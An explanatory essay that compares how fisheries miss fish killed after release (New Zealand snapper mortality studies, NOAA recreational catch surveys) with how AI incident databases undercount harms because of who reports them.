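# Unrecorded Fish Deaths and Unreported AI Incidents: What a Count Misses When It Records Only What Is Kept

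## How fish catches and AI incidents are counted

Catch records count the fish that people take from the water, but most cover only the landed catch, meaning the fish that people keep and bring ashore. Anglers and commercial crews also put back many of the fish they catch, and some of those fish die. An AI incident database is a public collection of events in which an AI system played a part in harm or near harm. It includes only events that somebody noticed, connected to an AI system and reported, and that the database's editors or software accepted. In both fields, the total includes only the cases someone kept, and it is not obvious what that total means.

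What a count needs to include depends partly on who is using it. A fish merchant needs only the landed catch, but a biologist who wants to know how many fish a bay can lose each year needs all the deaths, including those of fish that were never landed. Similarly, an engineer looking for examples of chatbot failures can learn plenty from an incomplete list, but a regulator can't tell from the list's length whether chatbots harm more people this year than last. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), warns that its counts reflect who publishes and are not estimates of how often failures occur.

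### Size limits, bag limits and the fish that go back

Fisheries managers work stock by stock. *Fish Stock Assessment 101 Series* (2012), a primer from NOAA Fisheries, the US agency responsible for ocean fishing, defines a stock as a group of fish of one species that live in the same area and mix enough to breed with each other. One species can make up several stocks. At that time, the United States had more than 500 stocks under management plans written by eight regional councils. Managers often limit catches with a quota, which *Fish Stock Assessment 101* (2012), a later part of the primer, defines as the most fish, by number or weight, that people may catch in a set period. A quota can cover a whole fishery, one sector of it or a single fisherman.

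A quota is hard to divide among many recreational anglers, so managers also use rules that each angler can follow alone. *Fish by the rules*, the Victorian Fisheries Authority's guide for anglers in Victoria, Australia, covers the two that matter most here. A minimum legal size is how big a fish must be before anyone may keep it, and a bag limit is the number of fish a person may keep in one day. The size rule gives young fish the chance to spawn at least once, according to British Sea Fishing's *Which Species of Fish Should be Returned?*, and in the UK keeping an undersized fish is a criminal offence. Low bag limits are meant to spread the catch over a longer period and among more anglers, according to the State of Maine's *Regulating Harvest*. Some waters also have a slot limit, which sets both a minimum and a maximum length.

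These rules limit which fish people may keep, but they don't control which fish take the bait. An angler must put back a 14-inch fish if the minimum is 16 inches, or a fourth fish after keeping the daily limit of three. Fisheries scientists call any fish put back a discard, whether it is alive or dead. Tighter rules usually lead to more discards for the same amount of fishing, and a record of landed fish includes none of them.

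Managers trade the rules off against each other. The Fisherman's *Editor's Log*, a column in an American angling magazine, gives a hypothetical example in which a July-to-September season, a bag limit of three and a 16-inch minimum keep the harvest under 5 million fish. If anglers prefer a 15-inch minimum, managers have to shorten the season or cut the bag limit to stay under the same cap. The column adds that managers also count a share of released fish as dead, such as 10%.

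That adjustment can matter a good deal because anglers release so much of their catch. *Recreational fishing*, Tracey, Arlinghaus and colleagues' chapter in the United Nations' world ocean assessment, gives an estimate of 60% for the share released worldwide, though this varies widely between countries, fisheries and species. At that rate, a perfect record of landed fish would cover two in every five fish that anglers catch. Size and bag limits account for only some of these releases, because many anglers also let go of fish they could lawfully keep, a practice that Germany and Switzerland have banned on animal welfare grounds.

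### Why anglers are harder to count than fishing boats

A commercial catch leaves records because someone sells it. According to NOAA Fisheries, commercial fishers in the United States must report what they catch, and seafood dealers must report what they buy. Crews keep logbooks, monitors collect sales receipts at the dock, and biologists aboard some vessels also record discards.

Anglers have no buyer, usually keep no logbook, and fish from beaches and private boats with no particular port to return to. Tracey and colleagues report an estimate of about 300 million anglers a year in fresh and salt water combined, of whom perhaps 121 million fish in the sea. Most countries do not require them to report anything. Brazil requires reports from fishing tournaments, but few organisers comply. The European Union recently made reporting of marine recreational catches mandatory, but its member states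 will need years to put the rule into practice.

NOAA Fisheries has estimated recreational catch since the early 1980s by surveying a sample of American anglers, along with the captains of hired boats, because it considers a full census of anglers infeasible. The method is weakest for fish that few people catch, or that people catch only for short periods, because interviewers at the dock seldom meet the anglers who catch them.

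The recreational catch is the hardest part of the catch to count. This matters little for the oceans as a whole, because the world's marine recreational harvest is only about 1% of commercial landings. It matters more for some coastal stocks, because anglers concentrate on a narrow strip of coast. They take up to the entire harvest of certain coastal fish in Australia and the United States. NOAA Fisheries puts their share at around 90% or above for striped bass, red drum, cobia and several other species on the American Atlantic coast.

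### What a stock assessment does with catch data

A stock assessment is a model that estimates how many fish a stock contains and how hard people are fishing it. NOAA Fisheries (2024), in training slides for new members of the regional councils, sums up its purpose in two questions: is everything OK, and how much is too much? The model needs data on catch, abundance and biology, such as growth and natural death. Most of the abundance data come from research vessels that sample the same waters in the same way each year. A computer simulates a population's births, growth, natural deaths and catches, and scientists adjust the simulation until it fits the observations. According to NOAA (2025), the parent agency of NOAA Fisheries, the model estimates past abundance and fishing intensity and projects where the population is heading. Managers use the results to judge whether a stock is overfished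 (too few fish remain) or undergoing overfishing (people are catching fish too fast), and to set catch, size and bag limits.

Catch data help the model estimate the absolute size of a stock. A research survey usually produces a relative index, which can show that fish are 10% scarcer than last year but not how many there are. Suppose that births and natural deaths cancel out, and that the index falls by 10% in a year when people remove 1,000 tonnes. Then 1,000 tonnes was about a tenth of the stock, which must have started near 10,000 tonnes. Real models use data from many years and many ages of fish at once, but they depend on the removals figure in a similar way. Removals include everything that fishing takes out of the stock, whereas a dockside receipt covers only what came ashore. Assessors allow for some error. NOAA Fisheries publishes each recreational estimate with its percent standard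 error, and the model fits the noisier figures less closely. But a standard error reflects the spread of the survey answers, so it doesn't account for deaths that the survey doesn't ask about.

### Two databases of AI incidents

AI incident databases began as a way to prevent accidents. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, introduced the AI Incident Database as a project of the Partnership on AI, an organisation of technology companies and civil society groups. McGregor argued that companies kept making the same mistakes because the field had no shared record of its failures. The database was modelled on aviation, where investigators file accidents and near misses in a common archive. McGregor partly credits this practice for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. The project took the idea of giving each case a permanent,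 citable number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, a public register of software security flaws.

The database opened with more than 1,000 reports, mostly press and academic articles, but several reports can cover the same incident. Eighteen of them dealt with the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, and all are filed under incident number 3. McGregor mainly intended the database for people who wanted to know what could go wrong with a product before they released it. He also hoped that researchers would use it to track rates, such as whether incidents involving policing were becoming more common. That use is much more demanding. Airliner crashes seldom go unnoticed, and the aviation figure uses passenger miles as its denominator. A collection of news stories about AI has no such denominator and may miss many incidents.

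The second large collection belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor entered its first phase in 2023, according to OECD's *AI Incidents*. At the launch, the OECD said it built the monitor to supply real-time evidence for policy and to prepare for a common way of reporting incidents. The monitor is almost entirely automated. A news platform processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, where harm has happened, and hazards, where it plausibly could. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that the result is probably only a subset of the incidents and hazards worldwide.

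*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Both collections have grown since. In September, the highest incident number on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was 1697. In early December, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards combined, about 5,100 more than in mid-2026.

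The two collections cover the same world, so the sixfold gap between their incident totals in mid-2026 comes from how people built them. Volunteers send reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors sort them. The OECD's software takes in far more news and sometimes records one event several times when articles about it appear more than four days apart.

Editors' choices also shape the record. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 148 incident IDs that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. At least fifteen of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. After noticing reports of AI-generated videos around an election there, Atherton searched back through the local press for earlier cases that media abroad had ignored. He warns readers not to use such clusters to measure how often harm occurred in a place or period. The earlier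 cases were added because he looked for them, and presumably no one has done a similar search for many other countries.

### The reporting fraction

The reporting fraction is the share of all real cases that end up in the record. Suppose 1,000 people in a country lose money to voice-cloning scams in one year, and 20 of those cases reach a database. The reporting fraction is 20 divided by 1,000, or 2%. Anyone who knew that fraction could calculate the total number of cases from the recorded number by dividing 20 by 0.02, which gives 1,000.

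Now suppose that the database gains 40 such cases the following year. Perhaps there were 2,000 scams and the fraction stayed at 2%. Perhaps there were 1,000 again, journalists took more interest, and the fraction rose to 4%. The record looks identical either way. Mengesha and colleagues split the problem once more, because the number of real cases itself depends on exposure, the amount of use that gives a harm the chance to occur. Put as a formula, their point is that

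recorded incidents = reporting fraction × exposure × harm per unit of exposure

and a rise in the total can come from any term on the right. Only a rise in the last one means that the technology has become more dangerous to use.

For a fishery, the nearest equivalent is the landed catch divided by total removals, which are the landed fish plus the released fish that die. This comparison is an analogy that needs testing. Fisheries scientists and AI incident researchers have built separate literatures. Mengesha and colleagues borrowed from epidemiology, where, as with AI incidents, case reports are incomplete and exposure is hard to measure.

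The analogy looks strained in at least one respect. An angler who throws back an undersized fish knows that he caught it, and an interviewer at the dock can ask him about it. Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model that marks down residents of certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone ever identifying the pattern. They count this among the harms least likely to reach any database. An interviewer could question all of those residents without learning that AI was involved.

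## From fish landed to fish killed

Suppose an angler catches ten snapper, keeps four and releases six, one of which dies the next day. She has landed four fish and killed five. People who argue about fishing often confuse the numbers caught, landed, released and killed. An interviewer who checks her cool box at the boat ramp counts four fish, but a stock assessment needs to include all five deaths.

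The same distinctions apply to commercial fishing. *Pre-catch and discard mortality in Northeast Atlantic herring and mackerel fisheries* (Tenningen, Zimmermann and Enberg, 2021) uses a definition of catch that covers all the fish people land, throw back, eat on board or use as bait. Some fish are still alive when crews throw them back, so the number of discards alone isn't enough to work out how many fish a fishery kills.

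### The release mortality rate

The release mortality rate is the share of released fish that die because someone caught them. It links the number of fish landed to the number killed:

total removals = kept fish + (released fish × release mortality rate)

For the angler above, the total is 4 + (6 × 1/6) = 5 deaths. If the death rate among released fish were zero, the landed count would include every death. If it were 100%, releasing fish would save none of them. Most fisheries presumably fall somewhere in between, so counting only landed fish gives too few deaths and counting every released fish as dead gives too many.

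The error depends on how many fish anglers release and how many of those die. Tracey and colleagues put the worldwide release share at 60%, so anglers keep 40 of every 100 fish they catch. If 5% of the other 60 die, fishing kills 43 fish and the landed count covers 93% of them. At the 10% rate in The Fisherman's example, the landed count covers 87%. If half the released fish die, it covers only 57%. The release share is the same in all three cases, so a high release share is weak evidence that the landed count misses a large share of deaths.

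### Fish that never reach the boat

This formula covers only fish that reach the boat, but fishing also kills fish that never do. A shark may take a snapper off the line, or a herring may squeeze through the mesh of a trawl and die of its injuries. These deaths are called unobserved mortality, and adding them to total removals gives the full toll of fishing. If a shark eats a newly released snapper that capture left too weak to escape, the death counts as release mortality instead.

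Fisheries scientists have tried to list all the ways in which fishing kills fish without adding to the recorded catch. ICES's *Joint Report of the Study Group on Unaccounted Fishing Mortality* (2005) credits the first set of categories to a 1976 review of Pacific salmon. ICES is the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, an intergovernmental body that gives scientific advice on fish stocks. It uses this sum, in which F stands for all deaths that fishing causes:

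F = Fc + Fb + Fd + Fe + Fo + Fg + Fa + Fh

| Term | Deaths it covers |
|---|---|
| Fc | Landed catch, including recreational and subsistence catch |
| Fb | Landed fish that people fail to report, or report under the wrong species or area |
| Fd | Fish that die after people release them |
| Fe | Fish that escape from the gear and then die |
| Fo | Fish that die in the gear and drop out before it reaches the deck |
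| Fg | Fish that die in lost or discarded gear, known as ghost fishing |
| Fa | Fish that die of stress, fatigue or injury from avoiding the gear |
| Fh | Fish that die because fishing damaged their habitat |

The last five terms are unobserved mortality. Unreported landings are different because somebody saw those fish. ICES cites an estimate of 90,000 to 115,000 tonnes of unreported cod a year in the northeast Arctic from 2002. It adds that scientists sometimes can't use what they know about illegal catches because the information is sensitive for a country or a skipper. They may therefore knowingly work with catch figures that are too low.

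*Causes and methods to estimate cryptic sources of fishing mortality*, a review in the Journal of Fish Biology, has a shorter list, which includes losses before the catch comes aboard, ghost fishing, deaths after release and deaths from the wider ecological effects of fishing. Its fifth category is deaths from several stresses or injuries combined, as when a fish survives its first capture but not its third. The ICES sum has no obvious place for such a death because it assigns each one to a single cause.

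Unobserved deaths are hard to measure even in closely managed fisheries. Norwegian boats catch much of their herring with purse seines, large nets that crews draw closed around a whole school. An overfull net can burst, and Tenningen and colleagues report that a single burst or deliberate release can involve several hundred tonnes of fish. Researchers who monitored 49 purse-seine sets between 1985 and 1987 saw the net burst in seven. Norwegian skippers now have to report burst nets, yet from 2011 to 2018 they specifically reported no more than five a year in the herring fishery, out of at least 1,000 catches. Tenningen and colleagues see strong signs that skippers report far fewer bursts than occur, though nets may have improved since the 1980s.

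### Counting the snapper that anglers put back

Release mortality is easier to study because the angler has the fish in hand. In *Characterisation of recreational fishing activity for snapper and estimating release mortality*, Maggs, Holdsworth and colleagues (2026) estimated release mortality for snapper in SNA 1, a management area on the upper east coast of New Zealand's North Island. Anglers there must put back any snapper shorter than 30 cm and may keep seven a day.

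The team first needed to know what anglers were catching. From January 2024 to January 2025, interviewers at 11 boat ramps asked anglers on their way out to record every snapper they caught. Those who agreed took a measuring mat and a data sheet, and noted each fish's length, the depth of the water, where the hook had lodged and whether they kept the fish. They returned records of 16,921 snapper from 1,746 outings. On charter boats, trained observers collected the same details for 7,092 snapper at 240 fishing stops.

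Private-boat anglers released 62% of the snapper they caught, and charter customers released 69%. Most of these releases were compulsory, since 84% of the fish that private-boat anglers put back were under the legal size.

A sample of this kind gives shares but not totals. For the private-boat total, Maggs and colleagues took the number of snapper kept from a national survey of anglers in 2022–23, and then calculated

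total catch = kept fish ÷ kept share of the sample

for each of the area's three regions. In the Hauraki Gulf, the large gulf beside Auckland, private-boat anglers kept 744,122 snapper, and kept fish made up about 36.6% of the sample. Dividing one by the other gives a catch of about 2.03 million, of which they released 1.29 million. Across all three regions they kept 1,303,142 snapper and released 2,136,151.

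That is about 1.6 released fish for each one kept. Before the survey, government scientist Bruce Hartill had estimated in Fisheries New Zealand's *Careful fish handling can help support sustainable fisheries* that anglers return about five undersized snapper for every one they land. His estimate was for the whole country, so the two figures don't cover quite the same fish. But if his ratio held in SNA 1, and the death rate below is right, more snapper would die after release than anglers bring ashore.

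### What happened to snapper in holding nets

The death rate comes from two experiments in the Bay of Islands in 2022. Volunteers on a charter boat fished at depths of 5 to 35 metres, and the researchers quickly moved each snapper into one of nine holding nets, each 15 metres deep. Divers monitored the fish for several days. The experiments used 960 snapper, according to Fisheries New Zealand's *Mortality rates of snapper released by recreational fishers* (2024). About 85% of the fish in the first experiment survived.

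It would be a mistake to apply that 85% directly to the whole fishery, because survival depends heavily on depth and on the position of the hook. As a fish comes up from deep water, the pressure falls and the gas in its swim bladder expands, which can injure the fish and leave it floating. A swallowed hook can damage the gills or gut. Maggs and colleagues give these chances of death, based on the experiments:

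| Depth of capture | Hooked in the lip | Hooked elsewhere on the outside | Hook swallowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 2.5% | 12% | 87% |
| 20 m | 24% | 31% | 81% |
| 30 m | 28% | 47% | 82% |

They therefore matched each released fish in their sample to a fish from the experiments by where it was hooked and how deep it was caught (under 15 metres, 15 to 25 metres, or 26 to 40 metres). For example, if an angler released a snapper hooked in the lip at 20 metres, the computer randomly picked a lip-hooked snapper that the volunteers had caught at 15 to 25 metres. If that fish had died in the net, they counted the angler's fish as dead too.

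Doing this for every released fish in the sample gave the share that died at each length. The team applied those shares to the estimated number of fish of each length that anglers had released across the fishery, and used a standard formula to convert lengths into weights. To gauge the uncertainty, they used a bootstrap. They ran the calculation 1,000 times, each time on a new sample drawn at random from their records, so that some fish appeared more than once and others not at all. The spread of the 1,000 answers indicates how much the result depends on which fish happened to be sampled.

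The estimate for private boats was 476,796 deaths, or 22% of the released fish, with a 95% interval of about 460,000 to 508,000. Swallowed hooks probably caused a large share of these deaths. Only 9% of the fish caught from private boats had swallowed the hook, but if the rate was the same among released fish, swallowed hooks caused roughly three in ten of the deaths.

### Number and weight

With these figures, the formula for total removals gives the following results:

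| | Kept | Released | Released and expected to die | Total removals | Share missing from the landed count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private boats, fish | 1,303,000 | 2,136,000 | 477,000 | 1,780,000 | 27% |
| Private boats, tonnes | 1,514 | 903 | 200 | 1,714 | 12% |
| Charter boats, fish | 237,000 | 462,000 | 105,000 | 342,000 | 31% |
| Charter boats, tonnes | 281 | 207 | 48 | 329 | 14% |
| Both, fish | 1,540,000 | 2,598,000 | 582,000 | 2,122,000 | 27% |
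| Both, tonnes | 1,795 | 1,110 | 248 | 2,043 | 12% |

Private-boat anglers released 62% of the snapper they caught, but the landed count leaves out only 27% of the snapper they killed, because most released fish survive. Counting all 3.4 million snapper caught from private boats as dead would give nearly twice the true number killed.

Deaths after release equal 37% of private-boat landings by number but only 13% by weight, because anglers mostly put back small fish. The average kept snapper weighed about 1.16 kg, and the average released one 0.42 kg.

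Managers set catch limits for snapper in tonnes, so 200 tonnes is the figure to compare with a limit. But a tonne of undersized snapper contains far more fish than a tonne of landed ones, and the undersized fish had most of their growth ahead of them. If all 477,000 had reached the average weight of a kept fish, they would have weighed about 550 tonnes. That overstates the loss somewhat, because some would have died naturally first. Even so, their weight when they died is a poor measure of what the fishery lost.

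### The Hauraki Gulf's share

The estimate soon became part of a dispute over whether anglers should have to report their catches. LegaSea's *Snapper discard mortality* (2026), a statement from a group that speaks for recreational fishers, wrongly puts the Hauraki Gulf's share of the deaths at around 23% by weight. Maggs and colleagues attribute 124 of the 200 tonnes from private boats and 38 of the 48 tonnes from charter boats to the Gulf, for a total of 162 of 248 tonnes, or 65%.

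LegaSea probably mistook the share of released Gulf snapper that die for the Gulf's share of all the deaths. Anglers released about 712 tonnes of snapper in the Gulf, and 162 tonnes of that, or 23%, died. LegaSea's *When and how was the last study into snapper mortality done?* (2026) also gives 23% as the Gulf's share of discarded fish, which is actually about 64%. The commercial industry's statement, Seafood New Zealand's *Fisheries NZ snapper study exposes scale of recreational discard and mortality*, correctly gives 124 tonnes for private boats in the Gulf.

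### Is 250 tonnes too high or too low?

The 95% interval for private boats, 194 to 216 tonnes, is narrow for an estimate of unobserved deaths, and it leaves out several kinds of error. Maggs and colleagues did not include the uncertainty in the national harvest survey, which they consider low, and they assumed that anglers kept as many snapper in 2024 as in 2022–23. Every run of the simulation also seems to have used data from the same experimental fish, in which case the interval doesn't allow for the chance that another 960 snapper would have fared differently. The standard error is about 10% of the estimated chance of death for a lip-hooked fish at 20 metres, but only 3% of the final total.

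Some sources of error would make the estimate too low. The nets kept predators out while the snapper recovered, and the researchers watched the fish for seven days at most. In laboratory work, a long fight and time in the air slowed snapper's reflexes, which could make them easier prey. The estimate also covers only fishing from boats, so it leaves out fish released from the shore. About 13% of the private-boat snapper came from deeper than 40 metres, beyond the range of the experiments, so the team applied the death rates of fish from 26 to 40 metres.

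Maggs and colleagues conclude that the true figure may be higher than their main estimate. They also tested a more pessimistic assumption for charter boats, where observers had noted the condition of each released fish. They counted every snapper that floated, bled or appeared to be dying as dead, although some would probably have lived, and the charter figure rose only from 48 to 52 tonnes.

A fish's appearance on release is a poor guide to whether it will survive. Private-boat anglers saw only 3% of their released snapper float, but the experiments imply that 22% died. In an earlier study of this fishery, *Size, condition, and estimated release mortality of snapper (Pagrus auratus)*, Holdsworth and Boyd (2008) found that 95% of released snapper swam away. They also allowed for later deaths from pressure injuries and estimated release deaths at 87 to 182 tonnes a year, a range they called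 preliminary.

LegaSea takes the opposite view from Maggs and colleagues and places 250 tonnes "at the upper level of mortality in a normal fishing year". It points out that the researchers had to transport the fish and release them into the nets in batches, and that all the fish that floated there died. Anglers can put a fish back at once, or vent it by piercing its body to let out the trapped gas. LegaSea adds that survey participants noticed an unusual number of small snapper that year.

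Some evidence supports parts of this argument. Maggs and colleagues accept that transport may have exhausted some fish, and that quick release or venting would lower the real death rate if it works. The nets were also only 15 metres deep, so a snapper from 30 metres couldn't return to the pressure it had come from. Holdsworth and Boyd also describe a 1995 experiment in which researchers kept 216 snapper from depths of 14 to 20 metres in a net for 15 days. About 5% to 10% of the lip-hooked fish died, whereas the newer experiments imply 9% to 24% at those depths. The older trial lasted at least twice as long, which suggests that the newer experiments did not miss many deaths after the first week, although its net presumably kept predators out as well.

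The case for venting is weaker. *Post-Release Behaviour and Depth Selection in an Important Recreational Fish Species* (2025) reports that all but one of 57 snapper tracked in New South Wales went down towards the seabed. Of the 32 released without treatment, 31 swam down unaided. The researchers followed each fish for only a few minutes, so they don't know how many survived. But they recommend releasing snapper untreated where possible, because venting wounds the fish and requires extra handling, and earlier studies give conflicting evidence on whether it saves fish.

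Anglers released 58% of their snapper catch in 2004–05, compared with 62% in the new survey. Using the 58% share would lower the estimate of private-boat deaths from about 477,000 to 400,000. However, the legal minimum length rose from 27 cm to 30 cm in 2014, which would have raised the release share even in an ordinary year for small snapper.

A rough calculation shows how much LegaSea's main argument could lower the estimate. In the experiments, 10% of the lip-hooked snapper ended up floating dead in the nets. If the experiment caused all of those deaths, the release mortality rate would fall from 22% to about 13%, and the total from 248 tonnes to around 150. But if predators then ate only about one in ten of the surviving fish, the rate would return to 22%. Nobody measured predation in this fishery, and *The understudied and underappreciated role of predation in the mortality of fish*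 reports that only 2% of papers on bycatch and on catch-and-release fishing considered it directly. LegaSea has good reason to think that the nets killed some fish that anglers would have saved, but without a figure for predation it can't show that 250 tonnes is an upper level.

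## Estimating catches that nobody records

The formula for total removals includes the number of fish that anglers release, which in most fisheries nobody records at the time. Data sheets like those Maggs and colleagues used would be hard to hand out on every beach and pier in a country, so staff in a national programme question a sample of anglers after they fish and use the answers to estimate the total. The main American example is the Marine Recreational Information Program, which NOAA Fisheries and its state partners run on the Atlantic coast, on part of the Gulf coast and in Hawaii.

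### Catch per trip times number of trips

The basic calculation is

total catch = average catch per trip × number of trips

*Estimation Methods*, an explanatory page from the programme, gives an example. Five people who make three trips each make 15 trips. If they average one black sea bass and two cod per trip, they catch 15 sea bass and 30 cod.

The two numbers come from separate surveys, described in the National Academies' expert panel review, *Promoting the Quality of Data on Marine Recreational Fishing* (2026). To estimate the catch per trip, state interviewers meet anglers returning to public ramps, piers and beaches. A mail survey asks households how often they fished from the shore or a private boat, and a telephone survey covers charter boats. NOAA Fisheries' *Why do we "estimate" recreational catch?* explains that each questionnaire represents the household that returned it and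 others that the survey didn't reach. If an angler exaggerates, the calculation multiplies the exaggeration too.

### What the interviewer sees

NOAA Fisheries' *Recreational Fishing Data Glossary* divides the catch into three types. Suppose an interviewer meets ten anglers, each back from one trip for sea bass, and the effort survey gives a total of 1,000 trips:

| Type | Fish it covers | Who identifies them | Ten trips | 1,000 trips |
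|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Brought back in a form the interviewer can identify | Interviewer | 12 | 1,200 |
| B1 | Filleted, used as bait or thrown back dead | Angler | 2 | 200 |
| B2 | Released alive | Angler | 26 | 2,600 |

NOAA Fisheries counts types A and B1 together as harvest, so American harvest figures already include fish that anglers threw back dead. The release mortality rate applies only to type B2:

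total removals = A + B1 + (B2 × release mortality rate)

At a rate of 10%, the total is 1,200 + 200 + 260 = 1,660 fish.

Live releases go in type B2 because they are back in the sea by the time the interview starts. The interviewer can measure and weigh the 12 fish in the cool boxes but has only the anglers' word for the other 28, including their species and whether the released ones were alive. The main exception is the headboat, a large vessel on which anglers usually pay for individual places. Samplers ride along on these boats and can watch the fish go back.

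If the effort survey counts too many trips, every number in the last column is too high, whereas if anglers overstate their releases in the other survey, only type B2 is wrong. If the ten anglers released 13 fish but reported twice as many, the correct total would be 1,530, only 8% lower than the estimate, because most released fish survive. But in a fishery where anglers are allowed to keep almost nothing, released fish that die make up almost all of the removals, so doubling the reported releases would nearly double the total.

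### How many trips did people take?

NOAA Fisheries has had trouble with both undercounting and overcounting fishing trips. From 1979 to 2017 it telephoned random households, and the agency's *Fishing Effort Survey Research and Improvements* explains why the resulting counts were probably too low. The survey reached only landlines, and households with only a landline were much less likely to report fishing than the general population. Whoever answered also had to describe the whole household's fishing on the spot, and often left trips out.

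A mail survey replaced the telephone survey in 2018, and it probably overstated how often people fished. It asked how many days they had fished in the past two months, and then how many in the past year. In trial interviews, anglers wanted so much to be recognised as anglers that they reported charter trips, freshwater trips and trips from before the two months. Someone who had fished last summer but not recently may therefore have reported a trip in answer to the first question. Asking about the whole year first lets that person truthfully say that they fish.

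NOAA Fisheries (2026) tested this idea throughout 2024 by running a revised questionnaire alongside the old one. The revised version asked about the year first, then about each of the last two months separately. Its estimates averaged 22% lower for private-boat trips and 9% lower for shore trips. The difference was largest in quiet months, which fits the explanation, since more anglers then have no recent trip to report. Asking about the months separately seems to have raised the shore estimates, so the change in question order alone may have lowered them by more than 9%.

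The test shows that the order of two questions can change the answer by a fifth. It can't show that the new figure is right, because nobody counted the actual trips. According to NOAA Fisheries' *2025 Peer Review of the Revised Fishing Effort Survey* (2026), independent reviewers agreed that the new design yields more accurate data than the old one.

### Memory, rounding and chance

The number of released fish per trip can also be wrong, because anglers can misremember their catch within hours. On five party boats off New Jersey and New York, observers recorded each angler's summer flounder, and the anglers filled in a questionnaire on the way back to port. The anglers overstated both the number they had kept and the number they had released by a factor of about two. An interviewer at the dock can correct the number kept by looking in the cool box, but has no way to correct the number released.

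Anglers also round the numbers they report. Someone who released four fish may say five, and someone who lost count may say twenty. Gentner (2025), in *Discord and Discards*, calls this digit bias. It does little harm if people round down as often as up. Gentner says NOAA Fisheries assumes the errors cancel out but has never checked. In his experience as a survey designer, people mostly round up.

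Some released fish are also counted more than once because anglers catch them again. Island Free Press' *Fish Study Finds Stock Estimates May Be Off* gives the example of bluefish. American anglers kept about 75% of the bluefish they caught in the 1980s and now release about 70%, so recent release figures probably include many more repeat captures. Counting a fish twice is reasonable when estimating deaths, because each capture could kill it. But Runde, one of the researchers, says that in three of the four tagging datasets they examined, survival seemed to improve after the first release. If so, a death rate based on first captures would be too high for later ones.

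Sampling error, which comes from interviewing only some anglers, is easier to measure. The percent standard error expresses it as a share of the estimate. An estimate of 100,000 fish with a percent standard error of 50 could mean anything from 0 to 200,000, according to *Marine Recreational Information Program* by the Atlantic Coastal Cooperative Statistics Program (ACCSP), a partnership that coordinates fisheries data. NOAA Fisheries urges caution when the percent standard error is above 30 and does not support using estimates when it is above 50.

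Those limits are partly a matter of judgement. ACCSP's *Proceedings of the Workshop on Percent Standard Error* (2016) describes a computer model run on 189 combinations of species type, fishery size, fishing intensity and sampling error. Stock assessments stayed fairly reliable until the percent standard error reached between 40 and 60. The organisers called these thresholds optimistic because the model left out other problems, such as biased data.

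NOAA Fisheries originally planned to withhold any estimate with a percent standard error above 50. The National Academies panel reports that users objected because they had to manage the species anyway and had no better estimates. The programme now publishes these figures with a coloured warning. In 2024, its national estimate of the albacore that anglers kept met the standard, but its estimate of those they released alive did not.

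### The charge that discard estimates are too high

Gentner works for the Coastal Conservation Association, an American anglers' group, and argues that these errors create a fictional "discards crisis". His main example is red snapper in the South Atlantic, which anglers may not keep on 364 days of the year. Federal managers say that deaths among fish released on those days use up the whole allowance. An inflated release figure does the most damage in this kind of fishery.

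Some of his evidence comes from comparisons with the states' own surveys. For three species in Louisiana, the federal discard estimates were 6.1 to 6.8 times the state's. In Florida, they were two to three times the state's for most of the species he examined. Gentner blames much of the gap on the mail survey of trips, and says that most of the discard problems would disappear if the effort estimates were a fifth as large. An earlier statement, CCA Florida's *Federal Data Gathering Fails Again, Undermines Conservation* (2023), claimed that NOAA's own research had found its estimates inflated by 30% to 40%.

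NOAA Fisheries has since accepted part of this criticism. It introduced the revised mail survey in January 2026, and in August it published new catch estimates for hundreds of species going back to 1981. The new estimates are consistently lower than the old mail-based figures and generally fall between those and the telephone-based ones. The long-term trends are much the same. The agency said that the revision would not change any catch limits immediately, but that stock assessments would use the new figures from late 2026. It also plans to combine state and federal surveys in a single system.

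The anglers were therefore right that the mail survey counted too many trips, but the error looks much smaller than Gentner suggested. In the 2024 test, the old shore estimates were about 10% above the new ones and the old private-boat estimates about 28% above. Correcting the private-boat estimates means cutting them by about 22%, which would reduce a sixfold gap between federal and state discards to a little under fivefold. The size of the cut varies by state and season, but it would have to be far larger than average to close a gap like Louisiana's. Something else must explain the rest, and it may be that anglers overstate their releases to federal interviewers or that the state surveys miss fish. Gentner treats the state figures as the better ones, but we can't tell which survey is wrong just from the fact that they disagree.

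The revision also leaves the number of released fish per trip unchanged, because that number comes from the dockside interviews. The anglers have independent support on this point from the National Academies panel, which concluded that the programme's quality standards pay too little attention to reporting errors, particularly for discards. From May to December 2025, ACCSP tested a possible remedy in eight Atlantic states. Interviewers gave selected anglers a waterproof card and a measuring tape before they went fishing, and asked them to record the length and condition of each fish they released. Filling in the card on the water should reduce memory errors, but the method still depends on anglers being honest and willing to return the card.

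### Diaries, panels and phone apps

Other surveys follow the same anglers over time, as New Zealand's national survey does for a year. Anglers who report often have less time to forget what they caught, and a phone app lets them log each fish as they catch it. The National Academies panel thinks that apps that measure fish could make estimates faster and more accurate.

The main risk is self-selection, in which the people who choose to take part differ from those who don't. Suppose half of all anglers catch two fish per trip and the other half catch six, so the true average is four. If the more successful anglers are three times as likely to install an app, its users will average five. Signing up more users in the same proportions won't remove this bias. Survey designers can adjust the sample to match the population's age or region, but the panel warns that this doesn't necessarily correct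 for differences in success.

The Sea Angling Diary Project relies on volunteers, and its catch estimates were much higher than those of a 2012 survey that used random sampling. *Catchwise* (Radford, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) checked the diaries by sending interviewers to randomly chosen stretches of shore in England and Wales. It estimated 2.7 million shore trips, close to both earlier surveys, and its catch estimates were similar to the diaries' for most species. Where the weights differed, as for kept cod and mackerel, the interviewers' figures were higher. They should have been lower if keen volunteers had inflated the diary estimates.

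The result is reassuring for shore fishing, but it doesn't cover private boats. Interviewers had trouble getting access to launch sites and met too few returning boats to produce an estimate. Many charter skippers didn't respond, so the charter figures may not be representative.

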